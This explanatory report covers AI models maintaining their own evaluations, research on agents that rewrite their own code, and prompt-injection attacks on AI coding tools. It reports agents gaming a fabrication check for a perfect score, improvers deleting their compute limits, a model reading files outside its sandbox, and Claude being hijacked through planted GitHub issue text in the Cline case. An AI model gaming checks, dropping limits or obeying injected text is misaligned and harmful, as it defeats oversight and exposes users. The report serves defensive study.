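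The result also did not transfer cleanly to the large production models that Anthropic releases. This may be because ideas that work in small experiments, including people's ideas, often work less well in larger models. Or the agents may have found methods that suited this particular test, which is a risk when they can make so many attempts to raise one score. It is unclear from Anthropic's summary which explanation is right. Either way, a safety team that had relied on the 97% would have expected too much from the method.

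Other tests also show Claude's strength at tasks with measurable results. Before each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback, but below expert level on two tasks that required more judgement. Safety research includes both kinds of work, and people can most safely delegate the kind whose results they can measure.

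### Claude as repairer of its own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that engineers used the model extensively, through Claude Code, "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. This infrastructure is the software that gives a model its test tasks, records what it does and calculates the scores.

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this position to influence how its own abilities are measured. It also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

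Claude could hide a safety problem without any bad intentions. Suppose a test puts a model through 1,000 simulated tasks, and in 20 of them the model tries to switch off a monitoring program, which crashes the test. An engineer with a deadline asks Claude to stop the crashes, and Claude changes the software to skip any task that ends in an error. The 20 cases then disappear from the results. The change at Trail of Bits similarly stopped a crash and removed the tool's output, but that team noticed the output was missing. In the invented example, the engineer would have little reason to investigate, because the results would show zero attempts to disable the monitor, as everyone had hoped.

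Mistakes in test software have reached published system cards. The Mythos 5.1 card corrects one by Gray Swan, a company that tests models against prompt injection. In tests for earlier cards, Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" although the models were reasoning before they answered. A changed default setting caused the error. Nothing suggests that an AI model made the mistake, but it shows how easily a test can measure something other than what was intended.

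### Whether Anthropic's reassurance is circular

Anthropic judged that using Opus 4.6 on its own tests did not pose a significant risk. It reasoned that models trained with its current standard practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason could be called circular. If Opus 4.6 had such goals, it might have altered the software meant to reveal them, so the fact that the software found none is weak evidence that the model had none.

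Some invented numbers show how weak. Suppose that before any testing there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that sound tests would expose nine out of ten such models and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.02 × 0.1) / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) = 0.002,

or 0.2%. Now suppose that a model with dangerous goals would manage to spoil the tests half the time. They would then expose only 45% of such models, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 1.1%. If the model always managed to spoil them, the chance would stay at 2%, however many tests it passed.

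The argument is not entirely circular, because the first reason doesn't depend on tests of Opus 4.6. It provides the 2% in the example, which is already low. Anthropic's August Risk Report gives a fuller version of the argument, in which one reason to trust the training practices is the company's experience with earlier models. If those models also helped to maintain their own tests, part of that experience has the same weakness. Another reason is the company's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, which seems more independent.

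Both reasons in the February card concern Opus 4.6's goals. They leave out its capabilities, a significant omission because the same card reports that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being detected by automated monitors. They also don't cover honest mistakes, and a model with good goals can still skip the 20 crashed tasks.

In a review titled *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions was "breaking down". Mowshowitz did not expect the process to give reliable answers for Claude Opus 5. These views are compatible, because a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor.

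### What would break the circle

The most direct remedy is for somebody outside Anthropic to run tests with software that Claude has not touched. There is good evidence that this finds problems Anthropic misses. Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5.1 that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught several recent problems, including incidents during cybersecurity tests and a case in which a model read files outside its sandbox. The company then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

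Anthropic's own checks also found serious problems. Some exercises in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and similar cheating then spread to other exercises. Anthropic inspected every exercise of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training. So internal checks are useful, but they are best at finding the kinds of fault that somebody thought to look for.

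An outside review of Anthropic's documents is less independent than an outside test. Such a review can expose a bad argument or an omission but is much less likely to expose a fault in the software that produced the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version, and found its evidence generally clear. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September for its ability to speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment.

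Another remedy is to adapt Wheeler's method of comparing compilers. Many tests use an ordinary program to turn a record of a model's behaviour into a score. People could write a second version from the same description without seeing the first, and run both on the same records. Unlike two language models, two correct versions should give identical results. In the example of the crashed tasks, one would report 20 attempts to switch off the monitor and the other none, and somebody would look into it. This doesn't work if the fault lies in how the software makes the records, and it is less useful if a language model does the scoring.

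Anthropic could also run the repaired tests on a model that people had deliberately trained to misbehave. If the tests failed to flag it, the repair would be suspect. This should work well against honest mistakes but is weaker against sabotage, because a clever model could repair the tests so that they catch every other misbehaving model and miss only its own misbehaviour, much as Thompson's compiler tampered only with the programs it recognised.

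All of these checks take time, which Anthropic's engineers lacked in February. Restricting Claude's repairs to the less sensitive parts would help, as would requiring a person to read and understand any change to how a test records or scores behaviour. Such changes probably involve little code compared with everything else Claude writes.

### What has changed since February

Claude is still deeply involved in evaluating Claude models, but Anthropic has added several checks. The table draws on Anthropic's system cards and, for Fable 5.2, on *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable and Mythos models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards.

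| Model | Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk | A notable check |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | A 24-hour alignment review before wide use inside the company |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Low | An earlier Claude model reviewed the alignment assessment |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Low | Tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents |
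| Fable 5.2 (November) | Low | Tests of whether the model would publish harmful content to public software registries |

Tests before a public release don't cover the risk that a new model could damage Anthropic's own systems, including its test software, as soon as staff start using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company wanted the 24-hour review to give some assurance against such damage before staff used the model. The model passed, but Anthropic also reported that early internal versions took a few problematic actions, and that it found problems in its own safety processes after it began using the model. One day is probably too short to find rare behaviour, and the company has since announced a longer waiting period for some uses.

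For the review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it whether the assessment was accurate and complete. Anthropic called this an experimental source of additional assurance. Such a reviewer can check Anthropic as well as the new model, because it can notice when the published account omits something that staff discussed in private. Few outsiders could do this. It is a poor check on faults that both models share, or on anything that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

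The disclosure about test repairs has become less prominent. The Opus 4.6 card had a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure, but the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 cards do not. This doesn't show that the practice stopped. The Mythos 5.1 card does have sections on the reliability of the alignment assessment and on the blind spots of its main automated test, which has limited coverage of very long tasks and groups of agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that three weeks later the company had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, and that Opus 5.5 had the best results so far on that automated test.

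Claude's growing share of the work has also made it harder for Anthropic to judge how much that work speeds up AI development. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but models now do so well on the company's older tests of research ability that the tests no longer help much. For Opus 4.6, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. A survey doesn't depend on test software that Claude has repaired, but in May METR criticised one in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its framing. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

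METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question with much greater access, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

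Anthropic had maintained in September that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace that was due to AI. Mowshowitz, who gives METR's central estimate as 1.9, strongly disagreed with the company's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The numbers allow either view. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution alone would raise the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

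times the earlier one, which is below two. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.52. A company that sets a threshold at two and then measures something between 1.1 and 2.9 can't be confident which side it is on.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but was uncertain.

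This was a much stronger check than any Claude could provide, but readers can't fully examine it. Although METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

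## Agents that rewrite their own code

Outsiders can see only part of what happens when AI companies let their models work on the software around them, but researchers have built similar, smaller systems and published many of the details. In these systems, an agent rewrites its own harness, an automatic test scores the new version, and the cycle repeats, while the underlying model stays the same. This is the purest experimental form of nested AI tooling, because each generation is a program that an AI wrote and that may write the next one.

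### From proofs to scores

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. *Goedel Machines* describes it as a program that could rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are not achievable for real software. For example, a tool for running tests may help an agent that runs on one model but hinder an agent that runs on another. Later systems replaced the proof with a score on test tasks.

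Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If Iₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, L is the model, and *u* scores an improver by how well it improves other programs, each round computes

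Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(*u*, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The average score on a test problem rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models. One improver that GPT-4 produced also beat the original on five other kinds of problem, raising the score on one of them, a type of logic puzzle, from 21.2% to 75.1%.

Zelikman and colleagues stress that this is not full recursive self-improvement, because the model itself never changes. At first they wrote the limits on computing use into the improver's own instructions, and the improver deleted them in later rounds. Later systems share this problem, because an agent can remove any limit in code it is allowed to edit.

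*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced a system in which a "meta agent" writes new agents, drawing on a growing archive of earlier ones, and tests each on sample tasks. The meta agent itself never changes, even if the agents it designs are very good.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine has both an archive and agents that edit themselves. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a command line and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. The system then ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent:

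1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best chance, but any agent without a perfect score can be picked.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
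5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The rule for choosing parents gives each agent the weight

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four such children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

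Keeping lower-scoring agents can lead to better ones later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The agents could not edit the archive, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents. But o1 had the official tests in its input when it proposed improvements, so it could in principle have leaked the answers. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the code changes and found no sign of this.

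### Where the gains came from

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real problems reported on GitHub, and the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agents view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and take earlier attempts into account.

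Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature missing. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks, so they differ from those above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
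| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

On SWE-bench, the version in which the first agent made every change still gained 19 of the 30 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at rewriting themselves. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change spoiled all the later ones.

The remaining 11 points may overstate the value of self-rewriting, because the runs had the same number of iterations but different computing budgets. The full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the versions without self-rewriting or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

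The SWE-bench agent also worked well with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of the tasks compared with 19.0% for the first agent. The Polyglot agent gained little more than one point when Zhang and colleagues switched it to either of two Claude models, which is weak evidence for their view that the improvements are general.

### What the successors added

Later systems changed how the search works. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) found that an agent's score does not match its potential for further self-improvement, so its system judges an agent by how well its descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more evidence for each change, such as the record of an unrelated agent's attempt at the same task. Changes to the harness alone raised a small Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

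*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists final scores on parts of SWE-bench of 50.0% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7% for the Huxley version and 78.3% for the Mendel version. The systems used different models and were not all tested on the same tasks, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from better methods.

The original system used a fixed step, written by people, to determine what agents should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. The new system did about as well as the original at coding, and it also improved at predicting which research papers conferences would accept and at writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. Without being told to, agents built a memory for lessons from earlier generations and a tool for tracking scores. One agent was predicting that 99% of papers would be accepted.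 The system's own monitoring detected the bias, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after a correction.

These experiments give better evidence that self-rewriting helps, because the researchers ran each version five times. The full system scored 0.710 on paper review, while a version that could not change its improvement procedure scored zero. The gap is less meaningful than it looks, since the first agent scored zero only for giving answers in the wrong format.

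The improved procedure also helped with a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, agents that had evolved on papers and robots produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original agent produced none that worked. But when both could keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations, the evolved agents' graders scored 0.640 and the original agent's scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

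*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that does machine learning research. The system, AIDE², ran for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It kept seven, each because it raised the agent's score on data the agent could not see. On four outside tests, the final agent matched or beat one that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

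The term "recursive" applies only loosely to the main run, because the engineers' agent proposed all 99 rewrites and the agent being improved never edited itself. In a separate test, the researchers had one of the improved agents do the rewriting. Over three runs, its average final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The researchers consider this result inconclusive, and it doesn't show that better agents made improvement faster.

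### What a person could still read

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps better records than many software projects. A person can look up the parent and score of every agent in its archive, along with the change that produced the agent. Nesting depth grows with each generation, but a reader doesn't have to go through the generations one by one, because the latest code contains everything the agent has inherited.

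When agents rewrite their own code but keep the same model, each generation inherits only readable code and text from the last. A backdoor like Thompson's, or a trait hidden in training data, therefore cannot pass between generations. The model may have hidden traits of its own, but rewriting the code around it doesn't add to them.

Someone checking the final AIDE² agent would also have a manageable amount to read, starting with its original code and seven accepted rewrites. That is far less than the million lines that the OpenAI team's agents maintain.

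Even so, a person could read every line and not know why the agent works. Srikanth and colleagues call their agents "complex and difficult to interpret" and say it is unclear which parts improve performance and which are leftovers. One rewrite, for example, added a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck. When the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. Because the rule looks sensible, a reviewer could easily have credited it with some of the improvement.

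Experiments could settle such questions, but they can require many tests. Removing each of the seven rewrites in turn would take seven tests, but the rewrites may depend on one another. Testing every combination would take 2⁷ = 128 tests, more than the 100 agents in the entire eight-day run.

### A perfect score without a fix

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its own agents. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not, invented a passing result, and later relied on it. The researchers set up an automatic check for such fabrications and ran the system for 150 iterations, using the check's result as its score.

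One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes, but it had defeated the check without fixing the fault. It did this even though the researchers had hidden the checking code and told the agents not to interfere with what it relied on. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that the researchers caught this because they had a "transparent, traceable lineage of every change". They could look at the change behind the perfect score and see what it did.

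Human oversight succeeded here, but the circumstances were favourable. The researchers had designed the check and knew what an honest solution would look like. The agent was only two changes away from the original, and a perfect score is suspicious. An agent that defeated the check on only some tasks and scored 1.7 would have attracted less attention and still ranked above the honest one.

### How selection finds faults in the score

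Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. If a system tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score, a rare hack is much more likely to end up in the final product.

Suppose that one rewrite in 100 defeats the check and gets a perfect score, which no honest rewrite quite reaches. (The numbers are invented.) If people used every rewrite, 1% of them would be bad. But a system that tries *n* independent rewrites and keeps only the highest scorer will end up with a bad one whenever there is at least one to find. The probability of that is

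1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 55% for 80 rewrites and over 99% for 500. Searching longer makes the outcome worse unless somebody improves the check.

The shop's chatbot shows another way that selection can go wrong. Its monitor wrongly counts the 30 days for returns from the order date. Suppose an agent rewrites the chatbot every night and keeps the version with the fewest flagged replies. If a version correctly counts from the delivery date, as the policy says, the monitor will flag its answers and the agent will discard it. Without selection, the monitor's error would only have left the chatbot's mistake undetected. Selection would also favor versions that avoid mentioning dates.

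*SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of how often agents improve a score without a real gain. The agents optimised code against a simple score, and the researchers then tested the results under more realistic conditions. The score had improved without a real gain in 73.8% of runs on GPU code and 46.8% of runs on programming contest problems. The share of such runs grew from 26.4% to 57.8% as the number of steps rose from 10 to 100. That fits the argument about longer searches, although agents may also run out of real improvements and have only false ones left to find.

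Subject experts have trouble preventing reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on mathematicians' experiences with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to raise a score the user defines. Reward hacking was a frequent failure, and one user said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes". An AI critic that reviewed each scoring method in advance caught many common loopholes, but others turned up during the search for better programs.

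In AIDE², by contrast, score hacking fell. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on 38 graphics processor coding tasks, a kind of task that had played no part in selecting rewrites. The first agent hacked the score in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. A likely reason is that AIDE² judged rewrites on hidden data, so a trick that raised only the visible score would not get a rewrite accepted. One rewrite also added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the result. The researchers could not tell which changes were responsible. The numbers are also small, and the final agent hacked only about three fewer cases than the engineers' agent.

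AIDE² also could have exploited a broken evaluation but repaired it instead. One scoring program crashed whenever a single test case failed, and a rewrite added a small patch to prevent this. The repair was useful, but it gave the agent some influence over its own evaluation, as Claude had at Anthropic. A person should read such a patch even when the agent describes it as low-risk.

### How much applies to software in use

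These experiments are only weak evidence that rewriting harnesses could lead to runaway progress. The gains in *Hyperagents*, which kept the model fixed, levelled off within a few hundred iterations. But AI companies improve their models as well as their harnesses, and if a company trained a new model on its agents' output, traits could also once again pass between models undetected.

SWE-bench tasks come with tests that show whether a known problem is fixed. Few businesses have such a clear measure of whether a chatbot treats customers well, and a vaguer score will probably be easier to game. In this respect, agents may be easier to oversee in the laboratory than in a business.

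The isolated environment made the experiments safer, because a bad agent could do little damage, but it also meant that there were no customers to report faults. Faults in deployed software harm real users, but those users are also an independent source of information about them. Companies may also keep people in the process. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) notes that Claude Code writes much of its own new code, but people review it.

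The dependence on an automatic score does carry over. Any company that lets agents keep any change that passes the tests is selecting for whatever the tests reward. Attackers can also target the tests. Roesner and Kohno showed that a tampered benchmark can leave lasting security faults in agents that rewrite themselves, though it does not do so reliably.

In the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could evolve faster than people can audit them, and that safety will depend increasingly on the quality of the evaluation. This is plausible, but reading the code remains just as important. Their earlier system produced the perfect score that made sense only after somebody had read the change behind it.

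In one experiment in *Harmony Harness* (2026), a harness scored highly for writing secure code, but the researchers read the records of what it had done and found that the code was not secure. They give the high security scores from their system's search no weight on their own, and rely on tests that the agent proposing the changes never saw. They also warn that an agent that can edit the files used to score it could change its own score, so the protection has to come from outside the code that the agent may rewrite.

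As the number of runs grows, it becomes impractical for people to read every record. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), a script searches all the records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents check each one it flags. This is a reasonable way to reduce how much people have to read, but the script is likely to miss kinds of cheating that nobody thought to describe. People would still need to read a sample of the records it does not flag, and probably the record of every winning agent.

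## A coding tool compromised through its own AI assistant

The researchers who built these self-rewriting agents also controlled what the agents read. Agents in ordinary use often read text from strangers, which appears to have let an attacker publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding agent. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job on GitHub in which Claude read every new issue (a bug report or request) and wrote a first response. On 17 February 2026, somebody published the unauthorised version, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines.

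### From a bug report to a bad release

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a prompt injection attack in which the text of an issue could take control of the assistant. Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness within days and tested it on a copy of the project, where Claude followed the planted instructions every time. The table combines Khan's dates with those in Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026). The 28 January entry comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an investigation by another security researcher, Michael Bargury.

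| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline switches on the assistant |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with planted instructions on Cline's real project |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release job fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the finding; Cline removes the assistant within 30 minutes and begins replacing its publishing keys |
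| 10 February | Khan passes on an anonymous claim that stolen keys still work |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked them all |
| 17 February | Somebody uses a key that Cline had missed to publish version 2.3.0 |

Khan tried to reach Cline on four days before going public and received only a ticket number. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

Missing the exposed key was an easier mistake to make. Developers install the command-line version of Cline from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 9 February Cline deleted the wrong npm key, then checked a management page that showed no active keys, even though the exposed key still worked. Trying that key would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires this kind of check.

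Version 2.3.0 stayed available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged it 14 minutes after publication, and that it was downloaded about 4,000 times in total. If downloads arrived at a steady rate, only about 120 came before the alert, so fast detection did little to limit them while the package remained available.

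The number of affected machines is unknown because one machine can download a package several times, and some downloads may have come from automated systems. Microsoft's security researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

Khan had feared a far worse attack, in which someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's extension for code editors. The extension had about five million installations, many of which would have updated automatically. The assistant's weakness had exposed the keys for publishing the extension too, but Cline did replace those keys on 9 February and found no unauthorised version.

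Accounts differ on how dangerous the release was. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and posed no security risk. Likhith calls it particularly dangerous to install secretly, because it can run commands and read files with the user's permissions. Both describe the software fairly, but Cline understates the risk. Even a legitimate agent with access to a whole computer is a risk to someone who doesn't know it is there. However, Cline reports that nobody took any user data, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also judged the overall impact to be low.

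### How strong the link is

Cline's statement supports most of the account in which a stranger tricked Claude, stole a key and used it three weeks later. It describes the weakness, says that it exposed the npm key, and confirms that a third party used the key on 17 February, but it doesn't identify who took the key or when. Khan was definite about the theft, stating in an update quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* that somebody else had found the tests on the copied project and used them to attack Cline and obtain its publishing keys. Khan was less sure about the release, writing that the person behind it had "presumably" exploited the same weakness.

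Bargury attributed both the January attack and the February release to one account, with high confidence. The planted instructions closely matched Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible in the copy of the project. The instructions appeared on Cline's real project 12 days before Khan's article, so the attacker can't have got the idea from the article and probably got it from the public tests. Cline could have fixed the vulnerability weeks earlier by acting on the private report.

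The evidence that one person both stole the key and published the release is weaker. The attacker's program had been deleted before Bargury could recover it, and the public evidence doesn't show the key leaving Cline's systems. A draft of the investigation, preserved in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), left open whether the same account had published the release or a third person had obtained the stolen keys, and the published version doesn't present new evidence that clearly settles this. The assistant's weakness very likely led to the theft, but whoever stole the key may have passed it on.

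An AI agent did part of the investigation. Bargury gave Cline's security notice to Raptor, a tool built on Claude Code, and reports in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* that it identified the attacking account within five minutes. Khan then had to clarify that two other accounts involved were Khan's own. AI made searching a large public record much faster, but people still had to establish what some of the findings meant.

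### Authority that nobody meant to grant

The attack followed a delegation chain, in which people and programs passed authority from one to the next. Each row of the table below describes one step.

| From and to | What the second party could do | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic to Cline | Run Claude on GitHub and choose who could trigger it | Anthropic's documentation warned against opening it to everyone |
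| Cline to Claude | Run commands on a temporary machine | Nobody approved each command |
| Claude to any GitHub user | Influence those commands by writing an issue | Nobody had to read the issue first |
| Issue-sorting job to nightly release job | Supply files through storage that the jobs shared | Nobody |
| Release job to anyone who obtained its keys | Publish new versions of Cline | Maintainers approved official releases, but the keys worked without them |
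| Users to Cline | Run a script during installation | StepSecurity's monitor, after publication |

By default, Anthropic's software let only people with write access to a project trigger Claude. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), part of the software's documentation, called lifting this limit a "significant security risk" and said it was suitable only for jobs with extremely limited permissions. But Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting job lifted the limit, and many projects copied the example, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*. Cline used the same setting, although it is unclear whether the setting came from the example. Developers are more likely to copy a working example than to read the warnings, so Anthropic shares some responsibility for this step.

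Cline allowed the assistant's job to read the project's code and write on issues, but not to change the code. However, the job shared storage with the nightly release job, which held the publishing keys. An attacker could tamper with files in that storage to make the release job run the attacker's commands and expose the keys. Nobody at Cline had decided to let strangers influence releases, and no single list of permissions would have shown that they could.

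A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let *D*(*x*) be everything that job *x* may do directly, and *E*(*x*) everything that somebody who controls *x* can bring about. If *x* can take control of another job, *y*, then

*E*(*x*) = *D*(*x*) ∪ *E*(*y*),

where ∪ means that the two sets of powers are combined. Cline had kept *D* small for the issue-sorting job, but *E* included publishing software to millions of developers.

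The returns shop could make the same mistake. Suppose its chatbot can't pay refunds but can add notes to an order, and a separate program pays refunds every night based on those notes. A customer who gets the chatbot to write the right note can get a refund. Someone checking the chatbot's permissions would see only that it can write notes.

Such connections are hard to check because their number grows faster than the number of jobs. A company with *n* automated jobs has *n* lists of permissions to read, but *n*(*n* − 1) possible ways for one job to influence another, or 90 for 10 jobs. Most of these connections won't exist, but somebody has to rule them out. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents in software build systems, finds that whether an attack succeeds depends on details such as the exact permissions, the network rules and where the system stores its keys.

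Nested tools can weaken oversight in this way even when people can read every part. Cline's configuration was public and written in plain text, and Khan, who looked at the jobs together, needed only days to see the danger. Cline's own staff could have understood it too, but they had not looked at the jobs together, and they did not act on Khan's report for 39 days.

### What exposed the release

The unauthorised release was much easier to spot than Thompson's backdoor, because the attacker had added one readable line to the package's settings and left the program unchanged. Cline compared the program with the previous version and found them byte-for-byte identical.

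StepSecurity's monitor detected a change in how version 2.3.0 was published. According to Likhith, earlier versions came from Cline's automatic release system and carried a signed record of their origin, called provenance, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. Cline's statement presents provenance as an improvement made after the attack, which is hard to reconcile with Likhith's account. Endor Labs agrees with Likhith that a trusted release process already existed and that the attacker bypassed it with an older kind of key.

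Cline was also fortunate in how the attacker used the access. An attacker who controlled the nightly release job could perhaps have added the extra line there, and the package might then have carried a genuine signed record that it came from Cline's own system. Such a record shows where a package was built, but not whether someone tampered with the files that went into it.

### The earlier attack on Nx

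Six months earlier, attackers had taken a similar route into Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, explained that Nx had added an automated job to check pull request titles, and that a fault in the job allowed text in a title to run as a command. An AI model had apparently helped to write the job, though none read the titles. Houwing (2025), in *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack*, found that the change was labelled "Generated with Claude Code" and concluded that none of the people involved had recognised the danger.

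Nx required at least one of the code's owners to approve every pull request, so this AI-written code passed human review. The label doesn't show how much of the faulty design came from Claude rather than the developer's instructions. Programmers were making this mistake long before AI wrote code. Houwing points out that a free scanning tool would have caught it, but Nx had not switched the tool on.

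According to the official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), Nx added the job on 21 August 2025, and about six hours later someone warned publicly that it was unsafe. The team removed the job the next day, then turned on the scanner, which found nothing critical. But old copies of the job survived in other branches, which are parallel versions of the code. Nx believes that attackers used one of these copies on 24 August to steal its npm key.

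Like Cline, Nx had acted on a warning but then relied on a check that missed the remaining problem. Neither team's mistake had anything to do with AI being hard to understand.

The attackers published malicious versions of Nx on the evening of 26 August. Users reported the problem after about two hours, but another hour and a half passed before a member of the team noticed. npm removed most of the malicious versions about four hours after the first appeared. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx, because an editor extension fetched the latest version whenever they opened the editor.

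The malware collected passwords and keys and posted them publicly under the victims' GitHub accounts. It also searched each machine for AI assistants (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable. Developers had given these assistants access to their files for work, and the malware tried to use that access.

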